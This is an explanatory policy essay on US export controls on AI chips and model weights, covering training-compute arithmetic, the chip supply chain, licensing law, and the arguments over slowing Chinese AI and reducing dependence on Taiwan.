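# US controls on AI chips and model weights: competition with China, supply-chain dependence and the evidence of delay

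## Chips, model weights and export law: the background

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make those chips. The stated aims are to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The government also tried twice, in 2025 and 2026, to apply export controls to AI models themselves, but gave up each attempt within months.

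### Training and running a model

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with what the user types. Training is the search for good weights. A program gives the model some text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of one), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

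The arithmetic is easy to estimate. Engineers reckon on about six operations, meaning single multiplications or additions, for each weight and each token:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 from the American company Nvidia, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real use, so a single chip would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them working in parallel would need two and a half weeks. The developer will also have used a good deal of compute (processing power) on experiments before the final run.

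Running the finished model is far cheaper per use. It takes about two operations per weight for each token of the answer, so a reply of a thousand tokens costs our example model 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on that same chip. The half-second flatters the chip, though, because the weights have to travel from memory to the processor again and again as the answer grows. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes and its newer B300 holds 288, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so the model needs two of the older chip or one of the newer. How fast it answers depends on the speed of the memory at least as much as on the arithmetic. (Many recent models use only part of their weights for any one token. This cuts the arithmetic, but all the weights still have to sit in memory.)

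Generating one reply takes little computing power, but a company with hundreds of millions of users, or with software agents that work on a task for hours, needs tens of thousands of chips just to run its models. A shortage therefore limits the number and size of the models a developer can train, and the number of people it can serve with the models it has.

### One chip, from design to data centre

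In January 2026, Washington reconsidered the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Nvidia designs the chip in California but owns no factory to make it. Its engineers draw the circuits with specialised design software, and two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, dominate the market for such software. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the US share of the market for chip designs and design software at 85%, and China's at 5%.

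The design files then go to Taiwan, where TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) builds the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC does roughly 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Current AI chips are made at the 3- to 5-nanometre nodes.

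TSMC in turn depends on lithography tools, the machines that print the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells tools that use it. Older tools use deep ultraviolet light, and a factory can make finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch government blocks exports of ASML's most advanced extreme-ultraviolet tools to China. In principle that should keep China from producing chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. American firms such as Applied Materials sell machines for other steps in chipmaking, and Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive coatings, as the supply-chain map in *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) shows.

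The logic die, which is cut from the wafer, is the part of the chip that calculates. It needs memory close by, and AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another to feed data to the processor fast enough. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the pieces in Taiwan, using a process with the trade name CoWoS. It sets the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit in enough connections. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before.

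In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A designer short of logic wafers can outbid phone and laptop makers for them, but almost all HBM and CoWoS packaging already goes into AI. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI finds that memory then took its place and expects the shortage to last through 2027. By the end of 2025 HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. China had been a large buyer of HBM. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, before new US controls closed the market. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for China's own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series.

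Finally, a manufacturer mounts the finished H200s in servers, which go to a data centre. The data centre may be in Virginia or Malaysia, and its customers can be anywhere with an internet connection. An H200 can go from Taiwan to its final owner without entering the United States, which makes a law about US exports hard to apply.

### Model weights and the difference a file makes

Training a model on this hardware produces a file of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, has defined model weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on a 2026 dispute over models from the American developer Anthropic, describes the weights and the model's architecture (the recipe for combining them)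 as together making up the whole working model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's permission, train it further or remove its safeguards.

When a seller exports a chip, it gives up a physical object that it can count and customs officers can inspect. Making another ten thousand takes months in a factory with limited capacity. Copying model weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The 200-gigabyte file in our example fits on a pocket drive and crosses a one-gigabit internet connection in under half an hour. Once a copy is out, the US government cannot get it back. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models, and requiring a licence for a file already on the public internet would achieve very little.

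Running an AI model requires both chips and the model's weights. Controls on chips therefore remain partly effective even after weights are stolen, and stolen chips are of little use for AI without a model.

Most people use the strongest American models in a third way, through hosted access. The weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code, and the provider can cut off the account at any time. Commercially, this looks like the sale of a service, but whether it is also an export became an active legal question in 2026.

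### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department controls most weapons exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), presidents used emergency powers to keep the system going for most of the 24 years before 2018, because Congress had let the earlier law lapse. The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It also requires the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase broad enough for Commerce to invoke it against an AI model eight years later.

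BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for finished equipment. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models, with E standing for technology. An exporter looks up its product and then the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. Nearly everything of American origin is subject to the regulations, and BIS can require a licence even for an unlisted item because of who is buying it or how it will be used.

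The Commerce Department has nine days to act on an export license application or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go up through three committees, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries. The process should end within 90 days unless someone appeals to the President, who has no deadline. A person convicted of a criminal violation faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

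The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, although BIS made clear in 2023 that exceptions are possible. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. By changing this policy, the government can loosen a control considerably while the chip stays on the control list and the exporter still has to apply. BIS did this for the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

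If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer on its staff, US law treats this as an export to China, even if the material never leaves the US. The company needs a licence for this "deemed export" if it would need one to send the same material to China. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications, about 4% of all its licence applications. About 44% of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

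BIS usually imposes controls by publishing a rule. When it wants to move faster, it can send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS doesn't have to give public notice of the letter and can withdraw it just as quickly. In May 2025 BIS informed the makers of chip-design software that they would need licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

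The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. It includes Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Violations can bring large penalties. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling design tools to a Chinese military university that BIS had listed in 2015. But because the list names specific companies, a business can escape the restrictions when its ownership changes. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the company under its new owner, and Honor resumed buying from American suppliers.

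The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control sales that would otherwise fall outside its export law, such as a Taiwanese factory selling a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese buyer. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but it uses American machines and a design produced with American software, so the chip counts as a direct product of American technology. If the chip also meets the specification on the control list and is going to a destination that the rule covers, the seller needs a licence from Washington, even if the seller has no office in the United States.

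BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei in 2020 and to advanced computing chips generally in 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to chip-making equipment and, together with new controls on high-bandwidth memory, brought South Korean firms operating in China within the scope of US controls. Countries that adopt matching controls are exempt, which gives allies a reason to legislate. The US had already negotiated such terms with Japan and the Netherlands.

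Remote use fits badly into these rules. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia has imported nothing. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, BIS took the view in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Commerce departed from that position in June 2026 with its order on Anthropic's models. In November it took a different approach to rented chips, with a licence requirement for the hardware that depends on whom the data centre serves.

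### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: BIS released its first rule on AI chips and chip-making equipment, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later amended.
- October 2023: BIS extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: BIS added HBM and more chip-making equipment, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List.
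- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips with a control on the weights of certain closed models.
- April 2025: Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a slower chip designed for that market.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before the rule was due to take effect, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records.
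- August 2025: BIS approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 12 June 2026: Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone.
- 30 June 2026: Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the order, DW reported.
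- 19 November 2026: a BIS rule took effect on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the books, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

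## Why US policymakers want to slow Chinese AI, premise by premise

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that set the direction of the policy. Until then, Washington had thought it enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals in key technologies. Sullivan said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

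Besides this race argument, Sullivan's speech contained two others. He praised the CHIPS Act, which provides $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, as a way to reduce "overreliance on foreign-produced chips". His strategy also grouped export controls with efforts to stop competitors from stealing American intellectual property.

The Trump administration joined the three arguments in much the same way. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) describes denying adversaries advanced compute as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It also calls for chip manufacturing to return to American soil, where foreign rivals can't disrupt it, and for the government to help AI developers protect their intellectual property. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made all three arguments in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*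 (2026). He said the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", warned that "one day we might depend on China for our own chips", and accused Chinese labs of stealing from American models.

### Three harms and their remedies

Refusing a licence to sell H200 chips to Alibaba would directly serve the race argument, which aims to keep China from getting stronger AI sooner. The refusal would not reduce US dependence on supplies that an earthquake, a war or a hostile government might cut off, because it would not build a factory in Arizona or find a second supplier of memory. The security argument concerns people who take data, trade secrets or a model's abilities without permission. The remedies for that are better safeguards, checks on who opens an account, and prosecutions. A chip ban may even make theft more tempting. In the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's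 Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, Moolenaar says China is trying to steal models "because it is behind us in the race for AI".

Legislators separate the arguments more clearly when they have to draft something. In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on China matches a measure to each gap it found. The MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment. The AI OVERWATCH and SCALE Acts deal with chip sales, the Remote Access Security Act with rented chips, and the Chip Security Act with smuggling. The committee wants the penalties for industrial espionage to apply to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In November, the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint report on American companies that rely on cheap Chinese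 open-weight models. Its first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", is industrial policy and has little to do with denying China anything.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as its sponsors introduced it, goes furthest in pulling the concerns apart. Before approving a chip sale to China, Commerce would have to certify that:

- the buyer will not support Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
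- the sale will leave enough chips and HBM for American customers;
- the sale will not shrink the American advantage in total installed computing power.

A sale to a Chinese video-game company might pass the military test but fail the computing-power test. In a year when chip factories had spare capacity, almost any sale would leave enough chips for Americans.

The arguments overlap in places. *Riley Backs Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on China* (2026), a press release from Congressman Josh Riley's office, presents the MATCH Act as a way to safeguard supply chains and support American manufacturing, although the bill restricts exports. Moolenaar supplies the missing step, which is that China buys more chip-making tools than anyone else and so may end up making chips that Americans need. That is possible, but this argument for restricting tools would have to be about ordinary chips for cars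 and appliances, and would not apply to the H200.

### The race argument

Taken alone, the race argument needs five premises:

1. A lead in advanced AI brings a large military or economic advantage.
2. Compute limits how fast a country's AI can progress.
3. The United States and its allies control supplies that China cannot soon replace.
4. Denying China those supplies slows it more than it costs the countries doing the denying.
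5. The United States can put the time it gains to use.

Most critics accept some of these premises and dispute one or two. Evidence can more or less settle the second and third, which are about engineering and industry, but the first and last depend on what AI becomes and on what American governments decide to do.

### Premise 1: what a lead is worth

Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers", and Moolenaar describes AI chips as "foundational to economic growth and military power" in the committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*. China's armed forces seem to agree, since a congressional commission reported in November 2026 that they were trying to get Nvidia's best chips (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). This shows that the chips are useful to an army, but not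 how much a year's lead in AI would help in a war.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) challenges the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all cognitive tasks, is imminent. Brookings accepts that if superintelligence were a few years off, and only the best American chips could produce it, delaying China by those years might give the United States a permanent advantage. But it argues that by February 2026 scaling had "hit a wall", the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and further gains would come from useful applications. If so, strict controls would mostly shut American firms out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese chipmakers.

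The claim of a plateau has not held up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a length of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Applications improved, but so did general ability on work nobody had tailored the models for. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

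Brookings could be wrong about the plateau and still be right that no decisive breakthrough is coming, since rapid progress is not the same as superintelligence. Whether a breakthrough comes depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), place it at the center of the debate over controls.

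Would a plateau have justified selling the chips anyway? Brookings leans on an essay by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a former builder of AI systems for the US government, but that essay gives a more complicated answer. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible futures by whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether a rival can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. For a China that is racing, their view of export controls comes to this:

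| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI reaches superintelligence** | Tighten controls as far as anyone can enforce them | Controls can buy time, but chip controls are useless if China has its own supply of compute |
| **AI levels off** | Controls still help to slow China, if they don't get in the way of American sales elsewhere | Controls bring little benefit and in extreme cases do harm |

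Controls keep some value in three of the four cases, so Brookings's conclusion holds only if there is a plateau and catching up is easy. As evidence that catching up is easy, Brookings cites GLM-5, an open-source model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it says matches American models at coding and runs entirely on Chinese chips. This is the stronger half of its case, and it depends on how closely Chinese models follow American ones.

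### Premise 2: compute as the limit

Some of the best support for this premise comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company never lacked money and that what held it back was the embargo on advanced chips, a remark Moolenaar quoted to his committee. At a Tsinghua University summit in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. The main reason was a shortage of compute, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). A company that trails its rivals has a motive to blame a lack of chips, but these companies have also tried hard to buy more.

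Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that the policy rests on an outdated picture of AI. Developers can get more out of the same hardware with better algorithms and model designs, and with more efficient ways of running a trained model. DeepSeek made its name this way. It economised on memory, trained on synthetic data, and released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American competitors. On this view, Chinese engineers mostly respond to a shortage of chips by learning to use them more efficiently.

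How much this hurts the premise depends on whether the goal is to keep China below a fixed level of ability or to keep it behind. Roughly speaking:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the algorithms

If algorithms become four times as efficient every year, a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American rival's chips can match the rival's current abilities in log 10 ÷ log 4 years, or about 20 months, without more chips. If policymakers are worried about one particular ability, such as breaking into a power grid, the controls delay it by only 20 months. But the American developer also uses better algorithms, and can read DeepSeek's papers, so it still has ten times the effective compute after 20 months. Greater efficiency therefore closes the gap only if the Chinese developer finds methods that the American one can't copy, or if extra compute brings such small returns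 that a tenfold advantage makes little difference.

Running the models also takes compute, and a shortage of chips is harder to offset with efficiency here than in training. A software agent that processes 10 million tokens a day on a model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 83 minutes on an H100. A million such agents would keep about 58,000 H100s running around the clock, not counting the time the chips spend waiting for memory. Ten thousand of the same chips could train the model in two and a half weeks. A country can therefore have a lab that has trained an excellent model and still have far too few chips to run it in hospitals, factories and the army.

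Chatham House unintentionally gives this point some support when it argues that the race is increasingly about spreading AI through society, and so less about having the best model. Small models on ordinary devices can do part of that job, but agents that work for hours on difficult tasks need data centres. That need for compute is a reason to keep the chip controls. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the compute of Chinese companies, but it objects to relying on them alone. It would keep them and add thresholds on the compute available for training, limits on who may query powerful models and how much, and checks on customers who use those models through the cloud.

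### Premise 3: supplies that China cannot soon replace

Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are the clearest case. The first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep them out of China. The Select Committee finds that China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale, and Moolenaar puts Chinese chipmakers at least seven years behind the leading edge.

The premise is weakest on the word "soon". The Select Committee cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much HBM as China in 2025 and are projected to make 70 times as much in 2026. A ratio as high as 3,090 tends to fall sharply once a country starts producing anything at all, and a 70-fold advantage is still enormous. But anyone who planned in 2025 around an American monopoly on memory had to revise the plan within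 a year.

China has also been buying the equipment to make its own chips. Its share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet tools rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, and in 2024 it spent $38 billion on products and services from the major foreign equipment companies. The Select Committee blames gaps in the controls. In its account, Washington successfully blocked extreme-ultraviolet tools for the whole country but restricted many other tools only for named chipmakers, and their neighbours kept buying. The MATCH Act would extend countrywide controls to every tool that China can't make for itself or buy elsewhere. The amended text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) considered in April requires a review of "key chokepoint" equipment every year for five years, so its drafters evidently expect the list to change.

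Most of the chokepoints also lie outside the United States, in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Chatham House warns that supply-chain partners need a steady American position to plan around and haven't had one. Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule and scrapped it, then relaxed the controls on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them. The Action Plan proposes using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs to pressure allies that "backfill", meaning they sell China what American firms may not. Such threats can hold a coalition together for a while, but they also give its members a reason to redesign their machines without American parts.

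For a few years, then, the premise looks safe for the most advanced lithography. For memory it has a shorter life.

### Premise 4: who pays more

David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI, reversed this premise. According to Khawam, Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which gives Washington leverage, than to push China into building its own. Denying China these chips gives Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition, and American companies lose revenue that pays for their next generation of chips. If that is right, strict controls slow China for a few years and then leave it stronger. China can also retaliate, as it did with rare earths.

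The reply is that Beijing means to build its own chips whatever Washington sells. Khawam quotes Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's chip industry association, who said in January 2026 that China imports chips "to catch up better". Beijing has reportedly made its technology companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. Under such a policy, American sales help China through the years when its own chips are scarce, without creating lasting dependence. Khawam reports that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

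Because components are scarce, each H200 sold to China uses HBM and packaging capacity that could have gone into a chip for an American or allied customer. Turning away a Chinese order costs Nvidia little while other buyers are queuing for every chip it can make. The Select Committee makes this argument against the H200 sales, and it is strong while the shortage lasts, but it would weaken quickly if demand slumped. Makers of lithography tools, by contrast, have no obvious buyers waiting to take over China's orders. Much of the cost of tighter tool controls would fall on ASML, and the harm would be greater for the Netherlands than for the United States.

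Sacks and his opponents disagree mainly about how hard China would work on its own chips if it could buy American ones freely, which neither side can observe. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would have the Director of National Intelligence determine whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts in that case, but it would restrict the sales without waiting for the determination. Beijing's conduct so far supports the bill's sponsors, since China announced its drive for self-reliance in chips long before October 2022 and didn't relax it when the H200 became available.

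### Premise 5: what the time is for

Governments and companies are racing without "a clear vision of what 'winning' looks like", according to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. The introduction to the Action Plan supports this. The officials who signed it, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, give the objective as "global AI dominance", which only means being ahead. Elsewhere, officials and their advisers suggest three specific uses for a lead.

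One reason to want a lead is safety. Sullivan and Feldman imagine a United States with no close rival, which could slow its own development until safety work had caught up. In their scenario, even a short period alone at the frontier would give it time to strengthen its defences and guard against losing control of the technology. But a pause uses up the lead, so a country that is twelve months ahead and pauses for six months is only six months ahead afterwards. The country also needs some way to make all its developers pause together. China may be a year behind the United States while the leading American company is only weeks ahead of the next one, and no company with a rival that close can stop on its own without risking its position. The Action Plan recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, but it also sets out to remove regulations that slow developers down, and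 it does not appear to include any plan to use the lead for caution.

The second use of a lead is military advantage, which depends on the armed forces adopting the technology. If a defence ministry takes three years to adopt a new system, a one-year lead among AI companies may never reach the troops. The Action Plan makes a similar point when it urges the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". But denying chips to an opponent can also weaken it directly, however the United States uses its lead. Sullivan's example in 2022 was Russia, which he said had been reduced to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Someone who defends the controls on these grounds doesn't need premise 5, but has to show that the chips would have gone to the Chinese military or helped it in some other way.

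The third is market share. The Action Plan calls for American companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and applications to friendly countries before Chinese firms can. A head start helps with that, but so does moving quickly, and a government that uses its lead to win customers can't use the same months to pause for safety.

### A one-year lead under two kinds of progress

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress in April 2026 that supplying China with the best AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). Unlike the moon race, AI may have no finish line. Adam Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on world politics depends on how the technology develops. He notes that many leaders of AI labs expect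 the gains from scale to continue, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years.

The first possibility is that the advantage from AI comes gradually, so each month of lead has some value but no single month is decisive. If the benefit a country gets from AI doubles every year and China is a year behind, the United States gets twice China's benefit at any given moment. If the lead shrinks to six months, it gets about 1.4 times as much. A government can then sensibly weigh a month of delay against lost sales or a quarrel with an ally, much as it would in any other trade dispute.

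The calculation changes if a lead matters only once it passes a threshold. Suppose that whoever first builds a certain kind of AI can make its advantage permanent, but needs time to do so, and that American developers would be six months ahead without the controls and twelve months ahead with them. If the leader needs three months, the United States wins either way and the controls add nothing. If it needs nine, the controls decide the outcome. If it needs two years, China catches up in both cases and the controls fail. The extra six months could decide the outcome or make no difference, and nobody knows which, because nobody knows how long the leader would need.

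That uncertainty is the best defence of Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", because each added month improves the odds that the lead is large enough. It also makes the policy dangerous, because a government that expects to lose permanently has strong reason to steal, sabotage or cut corners on safety. Sullivan and Feldman expect that even a China that had not been racing would start "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

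If there is a threshold, its date also matters. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and the act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If advantage comes gradually, the ban widens the gap for that period, which is a real benefit even if China later catches up. If there is a threshold and it arrives in 2028, the ban may matter a great deal. If it arrives in 2035, the outcome depends on who has the chips then, and the ban could have shortened the American lead by hurrying China into making its own.

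## What supply-chain dependence means, and which policies reduce it

If Congress bans the sale of Blackwell chips to China, American companies will still buy theirs from factories in Taiwan, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. Officials use the word "dependent" for several quite different situations, so how dependent this leaves the United States varies with the definition.

A country depends on a supply when it needs it, cannot replace it within a stated time, and someone else can cut it off. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is smaller than it looks. For example, a data centre needs steel racks, but another supplier can deliver them within weeks. A hospital may have built its software around an open-weight model and have no good substitute, but nobody can take away the copy it has downloaded.

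How dependent the United States is on Taiwan varies greatly with the stated time. TSMC bought its land in Arizona in 2020 and began production there in late 2024, so a company that already knew the process needed four years for one factory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full output now takes five to seven years. The United States could therefore replace almost none of what it buys from Taiwan within one year, but most of it within fifteen. People who disagree about whether the dependence is ending often just have different periods in mind.

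The effect of a cut also depends on whether it stops new deliveries or switches off something already in use. If shipments from Taiwan stopped, chips already in the United States would run for years, and the country would lose only the supply of new ones. A provider of hosted access, however, can end the service the same day. In June 2026, foreign customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

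### Who depends on whom

The United States gets nearly all its advanced AI chips from Taiwan. A Chinese blockade or invasion, or an earthquake, could cut off that supply. Pressing the Taiwanese government or TSMC to be more reliable would achieve little, because neither wants to stop selling. Production elsewhere, stockpiles, and measures that keep the peace in the Taiwan Strait would reduce the risk.

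With minerals and older chips, the risk is that China, the supplier, will itself cut off exports. China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium and refines most of its rare earths, and it has already restricted exports in response to American controls. Older chips run brakes, boilers and washing machines. Factories in Taiwan, Europe and the United States also make them, so a buyer can replace a Chinese source in months, but a shortage can disrupt production sooner. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the plant where the Dutch company Nexperia packages many of its chips, during a dispute over control of the company. Within weeks, carmakers were cutting production because they lacked parts that cost a few cents each.

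China in turn depends on American-designed chips and on chip-making equipment from the United States and its allies. Washington can cut off both, but China is closer to replacing the chips than the equipment. Huawei already sells a weaker substitute for Nvidia's chips, while no Chinese company can yet replace ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Those who want to sell China chips to keep it dependent hope the sales will lengthen the time it needs to replace them.

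Most other countries make neither advanced AI chips nor leading models, and have to get them from the United States or China. A country such as Saudi Arabia or Malaysia has some bargaining power before it buys, because it can choose between the two. It has less afterwards, because a data centre full of Nvidia chips also uses Nvidia's networking and software, and its engineers have written their programs to work with them.

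The "supply-chain risk" label that the Pentagon put on Anthropic refers to a different risk, that a supplier might interfere with the product it provides to the armed forces.

### Three meanings of "foreign compute"

Politicians who warn against reliance on foreign compute may mean that the chips are made abroad, that the data centres are abroad, or that a foreign company owns the hardware. A chip factory in Arizona helps with the first problem, while a power station and a building permit in Ohio help with the second. The third has to be addressed through ownership and contracts. Four cases show that these problems are largely separate.

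| Case | Chip factory | Data centre | Who could cut off the user, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip in an American company's Texas data centre | Taiwan | United States | China could stop the next delivery, but not the chip already running |
| The same chip in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese developer | Taiwan | Malaysia | The owner could end the rental at once, and Malaysia or the United States could force it to |
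| Huawei chip in a Gulf state's data centre | China | Gulf state | Huawei or Beijing could withhold spare parts, software updates and further chips |
| Chinese open-weight model on an American company's server | Usually Taiwan | United States | Nobody could remove the model, but its developer could stop publishing new versions |

A chip in a Texas data center is American in every respect except where it was made, so the United States depends on foreign suppliers for new chips. A Chinese developer that rents computing power in Malaysia relies on chips that are made, located and owned abroad. Renting lets it use chips it could not buy at home, but it can lose that access overnight. The United States does not depend on anyone in this arrangement unless its own companies also rent computing power in Malaysia.

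Buying Huawei chips may not free a country from American control. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without a licence. A Gulf state that buys from Huawei to avoid US controls still has to consider how Washington will treat its banks and its other suppliers.

An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model without using Chinese compute. Its reliance on the model is closer to habit than to dependence, although House committees have warned of American companies becoming "addicted" to such models. The company can usually switch to another model after some days or weeks of testing, and it can keep using the old one in the meantime. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, the company would lose future improvements, which might hurt after a year or two. Whether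 the model is safe to use is a separate security question.

### The argument for domestic production

The case for building chip factories in the United States runs as follows:

1. The American economy and armed forces need a steady supply of advanced chips.
2. Almost all of that supply comes from Taiwan, and replacing it would take years.
3. China could cut it off, and might.
4. Factories on American soil would keep working if it did.
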